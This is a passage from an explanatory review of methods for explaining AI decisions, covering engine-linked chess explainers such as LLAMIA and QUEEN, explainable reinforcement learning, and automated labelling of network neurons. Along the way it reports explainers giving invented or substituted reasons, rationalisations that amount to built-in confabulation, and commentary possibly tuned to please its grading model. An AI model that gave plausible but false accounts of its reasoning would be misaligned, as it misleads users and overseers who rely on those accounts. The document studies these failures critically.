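Harini and colleagues call the gap between the text version and LLAMIA "verbalization debt". To check that LLAMIA wasn't just benefiting from having more tokens, they replaced some of the 32 tokens during training with tokens from unrelated positions. Replacing four lowered the commentary score to 0.70 and replacing eight lowered it to 0.63, so the benefit depends on what the tokens contain.

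LLAMIA's most common approach to commentary, used in 40 percent of the cases examined, was to try a hypothetical move and consult Leela again about the new position. The text version could do the same but usually just adopted Leela's top move.

### What the gap measures

OpenAI's GPT-4o scored the commentary for relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency, but not correctness. The same ratings served as a reward in training, as Kim and colleagues had proposed for their own judge. LLAMIA may therefore have learned to write commentary that GPT-4o rates highly. This can't fully explain the gap, because the scores were already 0.58 with the tokens and 0.32 with text alone before reinforcement learning.

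Harini and colleagues argue that text cannot faithfully convey some of what Leela computes. But LLAMIA's commentary is also text, so if the tokens made it more informative, at least some of what Leela's printout left out can be put into words. A fuller printout, or a model better at reading it, might narrow the gap. GPT-5, with no training on the task, scored 0.55 when it could consult Leela through text, compared with 0.40 for the trained text version.

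The tokens may also help because they describe the position well, not because they reveal how Leela chooses moves. Playing chess doesn't require predicting which puzzles people enjoy, and a small probe trained on Leela's activations couldn't predict this at all, but LLAMIA's much larger language model learned to infer it. The language model could infer a weak king or a coming fork in the same way and write a true, insightful comment about it, even if that feature had no effect on Leela's choice.

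In any case, people had played most of the moves, so a higher score doesn't mean a more accurate account of Leela's decisions.

In the narrower Go experiment, Harini and colleagues replaced Leela with KataGo and had the system predict the moves of amateurs at two levels, 5 kyu (intermediate) and 5 dan (strong). It predicted 48 and 50 percent of their moves correctly, compared with 36 and 39 percent for a version that was given KataGo's top moves as text. This suggests that the method works with another engine, but the Go version didn't write explanations.

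### Twelve club players

Harini and colleagues also tested the commentary on people. They recruited 14 players from university chess clubs and kept the 12 who could reliably spot computer play in recorded games. All were rated at least 1700. Each player read comments by LLAMIA and the text version on the same 15 positions, without knowing which system wrote each comment.

The players preferred LLAMIA's comment in 72.2 percent of the 180 judgments and had no preference in 10 percent. On a five-point scale, they rated LLAMIA 4.2 for insight and 4.3 for accuracy, compared with 2.5 and 3.2 for the text version. The 180 judgments are not independent, because they come from only 12 people and 15 positions, but the preference is large.

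A second test measured what the players had learned. After reading a comment, they estimated which side was ahead and by how much, and the researchers compared their estimates with Stockfish's. In simple positions the two systems' comments were about equally helpful. In complex positions the correlation between the players' estimates and Stockfish's was 0.69 with LLAMIA's comments, 0.28 with the text version's and 0.15 with no comment. There were only five positions at each level of difficulty, so the exact figures could easily change in a larger study.

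This is better evidence than GPT-4o's score, because the players had to use what they read. It shows that LLAMIA's comments can help a fairly strong player judge a position, but not that they help a beginner or give Leela's reasons.

### Teaching a language model to read Leela

QUEEN, which Bhaskar and colleagues released in October 2026, connects the engine and the language model more closely than LLAMIA does. It combines BT5, a newer Leela network, with SmolLM3-3B, a small language model. Added cross-attention layers let the language model look up Leela's activations for each of the 64 squares as it writes. QUEEN can draw on every layer of Leela, including the early ones, while LLAMIA gets activations from only one late layer.

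At first these activations mean nothing to the language model. Bhaskar and colleagues taught it to interpret them with four sets of questions, whose answers a program could check:

1. Which pieces are where?
2. Which moves, captures and checks are possible?
3. Where will the pieces be after a given sequence of up to eight moves?
4. Which moves, captures and checks will be possible then?

During this stage they trained only the connecting layers and some new tokens for pieces and squares. QUEEN's accuracy on new questions ranged from 96 percent on the fourth set to almost 100 percent on the first and third. Access to Leela's activations helped little without this training. A version that skipped the questions was rated 514, the same as a version that got the board as text instead of the activations. The full system was rated 1782 at the same stage.

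The questions trained QUEEN to read the board position from Leela's internal state. None were about Leela's own assessment of the position, such as which move it ranked highest or which threat had changed its evaluation.

Bhaskar and colleagues then trained QUEEN on several thousand explanations by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, keeping only those that recommended a reasonable move. Next, they ran seven rounds of search and distillation (training a model to produce directly what it previously needed a search to find). In each round, QUEEN suggested three moves for a position and explained the position after each one. A second language model merged these into a single explanation of the original position, saying which move was best and why the others were worse. The researchers discarded the merged explanation if Stockfish rated its main line worse than QUEEN's first attempt, and trained QUEEN on the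 rest.

By the end, QUEEN's estimated rating had risen to 2697. The table compares QUEEN with two frontier models of the time, neither of which had access to an engine.

| | QUEEN | GPT-5.6-Sol | Gemini-3.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated rating | 2697 | 2071 | 2201 |
| Tactical puzzles where the first move was not a mistake | 91.6% | 81.9% | 82.5% |
| Quality of the variations discussed (out of 5) | 3.51 | 3.51 | 3.55 |
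| Correct use of chess concepts (out of 5) | 2.76 | 3.61 | 3.30 |

QUEEN found better moves but gave worse reasons. In one sample explanation that Bhaskar and colleagues published, it describes a black knight on f8 as still on its starting square, but black knights start on b8 and g8. Training may have encouraged such errors because Stockfish checked the moves but not the reasons. A false reason given with a good line could therefore become training data for the next round. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest a similar cause for the low concept score.

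GPT-5.6-Sol graded the explanations, including its own, so its lead over QUEEN may be inflated. Self-grading doesn't explain why Gemini also beat QUEEN on concepts. No people judged the explanations, which would probably be hard for a beginner to follow because they cover an average of 30 individual moves each.

The ratings are also approximate. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine Is Removed* (2026) notes that QUEEN's rating comes from 32 games against engines, with no reported margin of error, on a scale based on the known strength of Leela networks. It adds that Leela's network alone is rated 2987, 290 points above QUEEN. Bhaskar and colleagues use "verbalization debt" for this loss of playing strength, whereas Harini and colleagues use it for how much worse a system performs with text instead of activations.

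### How well language models play alone

Language models without an engine have also become much stronger. In *ChessArena* (2026), none of 13 earlier models could beat Maia-1100, a program that plays like a human amateur. ChessBenchLLM's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a leaderboard from late 2026, puts Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at about 2243 (13 games, 95 percent interval 2038 to 2449) and Gemini-3.1-Pro at about 2178 (18 games). The ratings partly reflect how well a model keeps track of the board, because a model that makes an illegal move gets one retry and forfeits if that is also illegal.

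A model of this strength can often find a good reason for an engine's move without access to the engine. This can help a beginner understand the position, but it makes it harder to tell whether an explainer connected to an engine is reporting the engine's reasons or reasons it came up with itself.

### Whose move does QUEEN explain?

To check that QUEEN doesn't simply copy Leela's move and then invent a justification, Bhaskar and colleagues chose 1,000 positions in which at least five moves had expected win rates within three percentage points of the best. QUEEN chose Leela's move in 46.2 percent of them, a different move from Leela's top five in 39.1 percent, and a move outside the top five in 14.7 percent. Its move therefore differed from Leela's 53.8 percent of the time, which the researchers take as evidence that QUEEN makes its own choices.

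This is reasonable evidence against pure copying. But if QUEEN uses Leela's activations to make its own decision, its text explains that decision and not Leela's. We can call this problem substitution, because the explainer has replaced the agent it was supposed to explain.

In the invented rook position from earlier, White must prevent checkmate on e1. Suppose Leela pushes its pawn to h3, while QUEEN moves the king to f1 and explains that the king now guards e1. QUEEN's move prevents the checkmate, and its explanation is true. A beginner could learn from the explanation but still wouldn't know why Leela preferred the pawn move.

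Agreement doesn't solve the problem, because two programs can choose the same move for different reasons, as AlphaGo and KataGo did with move 37. The 46.2 percent is also hard to interpret, because two unconnected strong engines would sometimes choose the same move, and Bhaskar and colleagues don't report how often that happens in these positions.

QUEEN's training makes substitution more likely where Leela is wrong. Stockfish's checks favour explanations that recommend good moves, so a faithful account of a blunder by Leela would tend to be filtered out. In the invented example, QUEEN would learn to recommend the knight move instead of the queen move to h5, and its explanation would leave out the miscounted defender on f7.

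LLAMIA's commentary explains moves chosen by people. When it predicts a human's move, its most common approach is to consult Leela and then choose a different move. This suits the task, but it makes Leela a source of information about the game rather than the agent whose decision needs explaining.

### Changing Leela and reading the explanation again

Neither study measured whether an explanation depends on what caused Leela's move. Replacing LLAMIA's tokens with unrelated ones showed that the tokens' content affects the quality of its commentary. To test faithfulness, an experimenter would have to change one cause of Leela's choice and check whether the stated reason changes to match.

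In the main example from Lin and colleagues' work on BT4, the network rated a pawn capture slightly above an immediate checkmate until the researchers switched off the feature that detects White's pawn on g2. An experimenter could start with this example, asking an explainer connected to BT4 which move the network rates highest and why, then switching off the feature and asking again.

A faithful explainer would report the pawn capture before the change and mention that the pawn on g2 had made the network less likely to choose checkmate. After the change, it would report the checkmate. An explainer that substituted its own judgement would probably name the checkmate both times, because it is obviously the better move.

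The version of LLAMIA that receives only tokens would suit this experiment, because the full version also receives Leela's move probabilities as text and could detect the new preference from them without any information about its cause. The experimenter would first need to train the explainer to describe Leela's choices rather than a human player's.

Switching off the feature might also make the explainer treat the pawn as no longer on g2. Asking it questions like those in QUEEN's training could reveal this. If the explainer still reports the pawn on g2 but no longer gives it as a reason, the change in its explanation is more likely to reflect the change in Leela's decision.

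The experimenter should also switch off features that have little effect on Leela's choice, since an explainer might change its story after any disturbance. A simple score would be

sensitivity to causes = share of explanations that change correctly after relevant edits − share that change after irrelevant edits

Suppose an explainer's stated reason changes correctly after 40 of 50 relevant edits but also changes after 35 of 50 irrelevant ones. Its score is 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10, so it barely distinguishes relevant edits from irrelevant ones. If only 5 of the irrelevant edits changed the stated reason, the score would be 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70.

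The same test works for a one-sentence explanation written for a beginner. "The queen can take on h7 because the bishop protects it" gives one cause, which Lin and colleagues have traced to three features. If an experimenter suppresses those features and the network no longer favours the queen move, an explainer that still gives the bishop as the network's reason for favouring it is not describing the network.

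## Explaining reinforcement learning agents through simpler stand-ins

LLAMIA and QUEEN both require Leela's activations, but a person who wants to understand a robot or a game-playing agent may have only a record of what it did. Much of explainable reinforcement learning works from such records. One approach is to fit a stand-in model, such as a decision tree that imitates the observed agent, and explain the stand-in. Another is to generate a rationalisation, which is what a person might have said if they had taken the action. Other methods use numbers from the agent's computation.

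### Conditions and causes fitted to behaviour

*Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) presents a system that lets robots describe their policies and answer questions from the people working with them. The system looks for a short logical condition that covers the situations in which the robot takes a given action, then puts that condition into a sentence template.

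Suppose a delivery robot's makers record three yes-or-no facts, which can combine in eight ways. The robot goes to its charger in these three cases:

| Battery low | Carrying a parcel | Customer's door open |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | No |
| Yes | Yes | No |

A short condition covers all three cases and none of the other five: "It goes to the charger when its battery is low, unless it has a parcel and the door is open." A non-expert could use this to predict the robot's behaviour. But the summary can mention only facts that someone chose to record. If the robot actually responds to darkness, which nobody recorded, and customers close their doors at night, the summary will predict correctly until a customer closes the door at noon, and then it will be wrong.

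Hayes and Shah applied their system to controllers with explicit rules and to ones trained by deep reinforcement learning. The summary may match what a rule-based program checks, but for a neural network it is a stand-in whose conditions may differ from what the network computes.

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) also wanted to answer "why not?" questions. Their main agent played a reduced version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players construct buildings, train soldiers and attack an opponent. The researchers drew a diagram of which quantities in the game affect which others. While the agent trained, a regression program estimated how strongly each action changed each quantity.

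Suppose a listener asks why the agent built a supply depot instead of a barracks. The program follows the arrows in the diagram from each action to the goal. It also estimates when a barracks would have been the better choice. In the published example, that would require three supply depots, and the agent has one. The program therefore answers that the agent built the depot to have more of them, so that it can destroy more enemy units and buildings. To keep answers short, the program gives only the first and last links of a longer chain.

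The diagram describes how the game works but not how the agent decides, so the program predicts the agent's next action by assuming that the agent will correct the largest gap between the current and expected quantities. Like Dennett's strategy of asking what a rational player would do, this works less well when the agent makes a mistake. The predictions were correct as often as 95 percent of the time in StarCraft, but only 57 percent of the time for a simulated two-legged walker, whose continuous movements the method handles poorly.

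Madumal and colleagues then tested the explanations on 120 people in four equal groups. After watching clips of the StarCraft agent, each person predicted its next action in eight new clips. Those who had read the causal explanations got about 68 percent right, and those who had only watched the game got 53 percent. That is a simulatability gain of 0.15, or a normalised gain of 0.32. The explanations did not significantly increase trust in the agent. As with the solutions in the children's chess book, the gain doesn't show that the explanations describe the agent's computation.

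### What a person would have said

In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) dropped the requirement that an explanation match the decision process. Twelve people thought aloud while playing Frogger, an arcade game in which the player guides a frog past cars and across floating logs. This produced 225 pairs of actions and explanations. The researchers wrote a grammar that generated similar sentences, then trained a neural network to translate a game situation and an action into one of those sentences.

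On three maps, the network produced the right type of sentence 69 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 20 percent for always choosing the most common type. But the grammar, which was based on human speech, determined the "right" type from the situation and action, so the test would have given the same result for any agent that made those moves.

Ehsan and colleagues defend this approach by pointing out that people also make up plausible reasons on the spot, and that we still learn something from them. But the approach comes close to deliberately building confabulation into the system. The comparison with people is also weaker than it looks, because a person's explanation at least comes from the same brain that made the choice, while the frog's comes from other players.

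The researchers also asked 53 people to imagine depending on robots to fetch their food. The three robots made identical moves, but one gave rationalisations, one announced its moves, and one displayed its utility values, the numbers that rate how good each action is. Participants ranked the rationalising robot first most often, and one said it let them get into the robot's mind. They ranked the robot that displayed numbers last most often, although its output was the closest to a decision process.

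In a follow-up, *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues replaced the grammar with more than 2,000 explanations from 60 players and trained two versions of the explainer. One received only a 7-by-7 window around the frog, which is enough for a reinforcement learning agent to play well. The other received the whole board, and its explanations tended to describe longer-term plans. Of the 65 people who compared the two, 48 said the whole-board version gave them more confidence in the agent, and 15 chose the window version.

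The moves in this study came from human players who could see the whole board, so the longer plans may have matched how they played. If the same explainer described an agent that sees only a 7-by-7 window, it could cite a log that the agent had never seen. Listeners would probably find that explanation more reassuring than one limited to what the agent saw, even though it would be false.

### Splitting the agent's own estimates

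Many reinforcement learning agents choose an action by estimating the total future reward it will bring. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, trained agents to keep a separate estimate for each type of reward, so that

total estimate for an action = sum of its estimates for each type of reward

To explain why an agent preferred one action to another, the method subtracts the two actions' estimates, type by type. Here is an invented example for a racing car that swerves when it could have driven straight on:

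| Type of reward | Estimate for swerving minus estimate for driving straight on |
|---|---|
| Avoiding a crash | +6 |
| Saving fuel | +1 |
| Making progress | −4 |
| Sparing the tyres | −1 |
| Total | +2 |

A rule then shortens the explanation by keeping the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. The disadvantages add up to 5, and avoiding a crash outweighs them on its own, so the fuel can be left out. A second rule picks the main disadvantage, the lost progress. The result is "It swerved to avoid a crash, although this cost it progress." If avoiding the crash had been worth only 4.5, the explanation would have needed the fuel as well.

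This sentence is short enough for anyone to understand and comes from the numbers that determined the choice. It says what the agent expected to gain, but not what the agent detected on the road. The method also works only for agents whose reward has several parts, which rules out a chess engine that learns only from the result of the game.

Even an agent's own estimates can mislead a listener. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested an older training method in a small grid containing cliffs, gold and treasure. One agent directly below a treasure chest kept walking into a wall until the game ended. The method had estimated each type of reward separately, as if the agent would afterwards pursue only that type. Taking the treasure ended the game, so every other move looked better because it seemed to leave time to collect gold too.

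The explanation "It walks into the wall because it expects gold later" is faithful to this agent's computation, but a listener would expect the agent to go and get the gold, which it never did. As with the engine that moved its queen to h5, the accurate explanation of a mistake sounds like a bad explanation. Juozapaitis and colleagues used a different training rule, which makes each estimate reflect what the agent will actually do. This makes the explanations more sensible because the agent no longer makes the mistake.

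### Testing stories about saliency maps

Saliency maps, which are heat maps laid over the game screen, also draw on the agent's own computation. *Explaining reinforcement learning to mere mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested them on non-experts alongside reward bars. One common method of making a saliency map blurs each small region of the screen in turn and highlights the regions where blurring changes the network's output most. The map contains no words, so a person has to work out what the highlights mean.

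Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that had used saliency maps. Forty of the claims proposed a reason for the agent's behaviour, rather than only saying where it was "looking". Only three of the 46 came with further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues then made up three such stories from their own maps, turned them into predictions and tested the predictions by editing the games. Two stories were about an agent that plays Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The third was about an agent that plays Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks.

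| Story | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Breakout agent has learned to aim at a gap in the bricks. | Move the bricks sideways. | The highlight faded when the gap moved left and grew stronger when it moved right. |
| The Amidar agent uses the displayed score to guide its route. | Freeze, reset, randomise or count down the score. | The agent's results changed, but the score stayed about as highlighted as before. |
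| The Amidar agent recognises enemies that are close to it. | Move the enemies nearer or farther away. | The highlight had almost no relationship with distance. |

All three stories failed when tested. In the second case, the displayed score clearly affected the agent's play, but changes in the highlighting correlated only weakly with changes in the agent's results (0.04 to 0.27). Someone relying on the map could not have told which changes to the score would hurt those results.

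These edits are also more valid tests than the blurring that produces the maps, because they leave a normal game screen. However, the study covers only one agent per game. In Breakout, the researchers measured the highlighting but not where the agent sent the ball, so the agent may still aim at some gaps. The results weaken the map as evidence for the story more than they disprove the story.

### A decision tree and a language model

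Zhang, Guo and colleagues combined a stand-in with a language model in *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023). They developed the method further in *Understanding Your Agent* (2023) and *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025). Their method uses an ordinary language model with no extra training, unlike explainers trained with rewards.

Their main test is a simulated rescue in a grid of 20 rooms. An engineer clears rubble and a medic rescues victims, some of whom are hidden under the rubble. The method has three steps:

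1. Fit a decision tree to predict the agent's action from facts about the rooms.
2. For the move in question, follow the tree from its first question to its decision, and write each answer along the way as a sentence.
3. Give these sentences to a language model, usually GPT-4, with a description of the game and a few worked examples, and ask for a short explanation.

One published path has 32 conditions, most of them as trivial as "engineer is not in room (3, 2)". A human expert's explanation of this path, written as an example for the model to follow, says that the engineer moved east because there is rubble in room (2, 2), which the engineer may be going to clear. The explanation is much easier to read, but it bases a goal on one condition, and none of the 32 mentions a goal.

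The researchers programmed the agents, so they knew each one's strategy. "Rescuers" cleared rubble and saved victims as soon as they found them. "Explorers" visited every room first. A third type followed a fixed route and ignored everything else. The table shows how often GPT-4 identified the right strategy. The first two columns cover moves that both a rescuer and an explorer would have made, and each figure in them is based on 20 explanations.

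| What GPT-4 received | Rescuer | Explorer | Fixed route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions from the tree | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| The situation and a sample of recorded moves | 60% | 0% | 5% |
| The situation only | 70% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4 tended to assume that any agent would help as soon as it could, so its explanations of rescuers looked well informed even when it had no information about the particular agent. The assumption was wrong for explorers, and only the tree's conditions corrected it. The correction worked better for general strategies than for details. When an explorer was heading for a distant room, GPT-4 named the right destination in only 25 percent of the explanations based on the tree.

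The tree also reduced hallucinations, meaning invented facts or faulty reasoning. They appeared in 0 to 15 percent of explanations based on the tree, depending on the agent and situation, and in 12 to 60 percent of those based on the situation alone. In the November 2023 participant study, half of the explanations based on recorded moves contained a hallucination.

GPT-4 then used its own explanations to predict each agent's next action. With the tree's conditions, it was usually right 80 to 95 percent of the time. This fell to 40 percent when a rescuer was about to finish a task, because the path covers only the current decision. For the fixed-route agent, GPT-4 predicted 65 percent of next actions when given recorded moves, but never identified the reason for them. It noticed that the agent moved north and south, but not that it was following a set route. With the tree, it predicted only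 40 percent of the actions but gave the right reason for 25 percent.

### Inventions that people miss

In both 2023 studies, people preferred GPT-4's explanations to a plain list of the tree's conditions, and did not prefer a human expert's explanations to GPT-4's. The larger study had 40 participants, who made 1,106 comparisons. They could check the explanations against what the agent did next, but Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in preference between explanations with and without hallucinations.

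The 2025 study tested understanding more directly. Its 29 participants, mostly university students, watched a clip and predicted the agent's next move. They then read an explanation, marked anything in it that seemed false, and predicted again. The odds of a correct prediction were 4 to 18 times as high with explanations based on the tree as with no explanation, a plain list of conditions, or an explanation based on recorded moves. The odds did not differ significantly between the tree-based explanations and the human expert's, although participants liked the expert's better.

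Real hallucinations did not significantly reduce the accuracy of people's predictions. They lowered an explanation's rated helpfulness in only one of three comparisons, the one with the plain list. There was also no significant link between the explanations that participants marked as false and those that contained a hallucination. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people cannot reliably detect hallucinations, so developers need to prevent them.

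The conclusion is sensible, but a study this small can't show that inventions are harmless or undetectable. By the reported figures, participants' odds of marking an explanation as false were about 1.6 times as high when it contained an invention as when it didn't. Given the standard error, the plausible range is roughly 0.3 to 10 times, so participants may have been unable to spot inventions or quite good at it. The estimates for prediction accuracy are also imprecise. In one comparison, inventions could have halved or doubled the odds of a correct prediction.

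An invented detail in an explanation could leave readers' predictions unchanged. Suppose an explanation says, "The medic is going west to an unexplored room, since the room to the east has no victim." If there is a victim to the east, the reason is false, but anyone who believes the sentence will still correctly predict a move west. The explanation would get a perfect score on a test based only on the next move.

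Some participants also knew that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but liked it at least as much as the better one, saying it could have been true of a different agent. By that standard, nearly any sensible explanation would be acceptable, even if it is wrong about the agent it describes.

### Where the errors enter

This kind of explanation can be wrong if the tree doesn't imitate the agent accurately or if the language model misdescribes the tree.

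In the rescue game, the trees chose the same action as the agent 83 to 100 percent of the time. They agreed about 78 percent of the time in Pac-Man and about 75 percent in another small game. These figures are averages over all the situations that came up in play, but listeners ask about the surprising moves, which may be rare cases that the tree learned badly.

Suppose an engineer nearly always clears rubble when it finds some, but walks past if the medic is waiting at another pile. The tree has learned the habit and mostly missed the exception. In 1,000 moves, the results might look like this:

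| Moves | Number | Tree agrees with agent | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 940 | 930 | 98.9% |
| Surprising | 60 | 20 | 33.3% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

A developer could truthfully advertise a stand-in tree as 95 percent accurate, but the tree is wrong about two out of three surprising moves, and those may be the only moves a listener asks about. If the agent walked past the rubble and the tree would have cleared it, the tree can't explain why the agent walked past.

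Zhang and colleagues give an explanation only when the tree and the agent choose the same action. This avoids the worst outcome, which is explaining a decision the agent didn't make, but in this example it would leave 40 of the 60 questions unanswered. The listener gets the least help with the moves that are hardest to understand.

The tree and the agent can also choose the same action for different reasons. The tree might send the engineer past the rubble because the next room is unexplored, while the agent was responding to the medic. Suppose the tree's reason matches the agent's in 15 of the 20 remaining cases, and the language model reports 12 of those correctly. Then 12 of the 20 explanations are faithful, and they answer only a fifth of the listener's 60 questions.

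The tree standing in for the fixed-route agent matched every action, yet GPT-4 misidentified the agent's strategy in 20 percent of explanations. Either some of the tree's conditions were misleading or GPT-4 misread them, but we can't tell which from the overall score.

Each step therefore needs its own test. The second is easier to check because the path is a list of conditions, and a program or a person can compare every claim in the explanation with it. But a check for hallucinations can't detect a fault in the first step, since an explanation may report the tree perfectly and still be wrong about the agent. To test the first step, an experimenter has to edit the situation, as Atrey and colleagues did, and see whether the agent responds to the conditions the tree uses.

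In a conversation published in Zhang and colleagues' first paper, a user asked why the medic had not considered a victim in room (2, 2). GPT-4 replied that if the victim was missing from the tree's conditions, the medic may not have taken it into account. The researchers had told GPT-4 to reason this way. But a tree can leave out any fact that isn't needed to predict the action. A medic that ignores victims could take the same path as one that noticed this victim but judged it too far away. Moving the victim into the room next to the medic's would help tell them apart, because only the second medic should change course.

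## Language models that label the parts of a network

Automated interpretability describes the agent's network piece by piece instead of replacing it with a simpler stand-in tree. A language model writes a short label for each neuron (a unit that computes a single activation) or each feature (a pattern that can spread over many neurons). Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a large set of features, using only a few at a time. If the labels were right, an explainer might be able to combine them into an account of why the network chose a move.

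### Writing a label and scoring it

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the typical procedure:

1. Collect inputs that activate the feature, and have a language model write a label of about 10 to 20 tokens.
2. Give a language model the label without the activations, and have it predict how active the feature will be on each part of some other inputs.
3. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

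With aᵢ for the actual activity on input i, pᵢ for the predicted activity, and ā and p̄ for their averages, the score is

score = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²)

Suppose a feature in a chess network responds to checks by bishops, and the label is "the king is in check".

| Position | Actual activity | Predicted activity |
|---|---|---|
| A bishop gives check from far away | 8 | 10 |
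| A bishop gives check from close by | 6 | 10 |
| A bishop attacks a queen | 1 | 0 |
| An ordinary opening position | 0 | 0 |
| An ordinary endgame position | 0 | 0 |

The averages are 3 and 4. The top of the fraction comes to 80 and the bottom to about 82, so the label scores 0.98.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced this kind of scoring at OpenAI in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older and much smaller language model. OpenAI reported that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly. More than 1,000 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8, but most of those neurons were not very interesting. GPT-4 also wrote worse labels than people, though its scores improved when it looked for counterexamples and revised its work.

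Those results are for 2023 models, and labelling has since become much cheaper. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features with its pipeline would cost $1,300 to $8,500, depending on the language model used, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods.

### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

The label in the chess example is too broad, because the feature ignores checks by other pieces. The score doesn't reflect this because none of the five positions contains such a check. Replacing the two ordinary positions with a rook check and a knight check lowers the score from 0.98 to 0.30, because the label leads to a prediction of 10 for each while the feature stays at 0.

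Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, found this problem among OpenAI's best labels. OpenAI had scored each label on ten passages, five that strongly activated the neuron and five chosen at random. A random passage seldom contains the word that would expose a label as too broad. Huang and colleagues took 300 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8 and wrote new sentences to fit each label. Only 64 percent of these sentences activated the neuron. The labels also covered only half of the inputs that did activate the neurons, so many were too narrow as well. Among these labels, those with higher OpenAI scores did no better on the new test (the correlation was −0.1).

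Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, checked the methods used to score labels. In their example, a neuron is active on pictures of two dogs and a cat, but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. A tester who looks only at the active pictures will give "animal" a perfect mark, since all three show animals. "Dog" also gets a perfect mark if the tester checks only whether pictures matching the label activate the neuron. The right label, "pet", scores highest only if the test penalises both labels that are too broad and labels that are too narrow.

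Two sanity checks test the methods used to score labels. One removes half of the examples that a correct label covers, and the other adds random examples until it covers twice as many. A sound scoring method should give the altered label a lower score. Only five of the 18 methods tested passed both checks. Ordinary correlation was one of them, and it lowered the score for more than 99 percent of real neurons when examples were added. When correlation was calculated on a mixture of top and random inputs, as OpenAI did, it lowered the score for only about 60 percent. The choice of inputs can therefore make a sound formula unreliable.

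Having people score labels on a fair sample used to be expensive. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, cut the estimated cost of one comparison from $108,000 to $720 by choosing the most informative pictures and combining the raters' answers more carefully. In the two vision networks they studied, weighted lists such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat" described neurons better than the sentences that language models wrote.

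Another fix is to change the labelling model's input. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives it ten texts that activate the feature and ten that don't, so that it can compare them. The inactive examples need to closely resemble the active ones. In the bishop example, ten inactive positions without a check would still suggest the label "the king is in check", while ten with checks by other pieces would point to the bishop.

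Shortening a label for non-experts tends to broaden it. For example, "a bishop gives check along a diagonal" becomes "check", and then perhaps "danger to the king". Each version is easier to read and still fits the feature's strongest examples, so a score based mainly on those examples barely falls when the label loses detail.

### What a part causes

A label can describe perfectly what activates a neuron without explaining what the neuron does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might make the next word start with a capital letter or count sentences. Similarly, a feature in a chess network that detects an exposed king could favour an attack or a defensive move.

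Huang and colleagues used activation patching to test whether neurons affect the model's output as their labels suggest. GPT-2 completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron represents the year, giving it the activation it had for the year 2000 should change the answer to 2001. They tried this with groups of neurons on several tasks involving numbers, verbs, times and places. On most tasks, choosing neurons by OpenAI's labels and scores worked about as well as choosing them at random. Choosing neurons whose activity tracked the relevant words worked far better, so the network contained useful neurons that the labels did not identify. They found no task in which changing one neuron was enough.

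*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) bases labels on effects instead. The method strengthens a feature, records which words become more likely, and has a language model describe those words. These labels captured a feature's effect on the output better than labels based on its inputs did, and combining the two worked best overall. For a chess network, the equivalent would be to record which moves become more likely. An explainer needs both kinds of label to write "the exposed king made it attack", because the input label supports only "it detected an exposed king".

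### Guarantees and multiple meanings

Even with a sound scoring method, a label may come out on top because of the particular inputs in the test. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive limits on this error for vision networks. If the score is accuracy, meaning the share of pictures on which the label and the neuron agree, then with probability at least 1 − δ every candidate label's measured accuracy is within

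√(ln(2 × number of labels / δ) / (2 × number of pictures))

of its true accuracy. With 1,000 candidate labels, 10,000 pictures and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points. The label that wins the test can therefore be at most 4.6 points less accurate than the best one on the list.

The guarantee is useful only if the score is a good measure of how well a label fits. If a neuron is active on one picture in a thousand, a label that fits no pictures is 99.9 percent accurate. Accuracy is one of the methods that failed both of Oikarinen and colleagues' sanity checks. Yan and colleagues also derive limits for better scores, but these limits can require many more pictures when a concept is rare.

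They also measure stability by repeating the labelling on 100 random resamples of the pictures and keeping the labels that win most often. The resulting short list has a guaranteed chance of containing the right label, provided that label was among the candidates and beats the others by a clear margin. If a chess feature had no human name, the right label would not be among the candidates, but the procedure would still return a list of familiar words.

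Many neurons also respond to several unrelated things, so no single label fits. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) splits the labeling between several language-model agents. One writes a broad description, another breaks it into separate conditions, a program groups similar conditions, and a final agent rewrites each group's label up to five times to raise its correlation score. In three small language models, neurons averaged 2.2 to 5.5 meanings each, depending on the model and layer. Rewriting raised the scores by roughly 0.05 to 0.10, for example from 0.334 to 0.390 in one layer.

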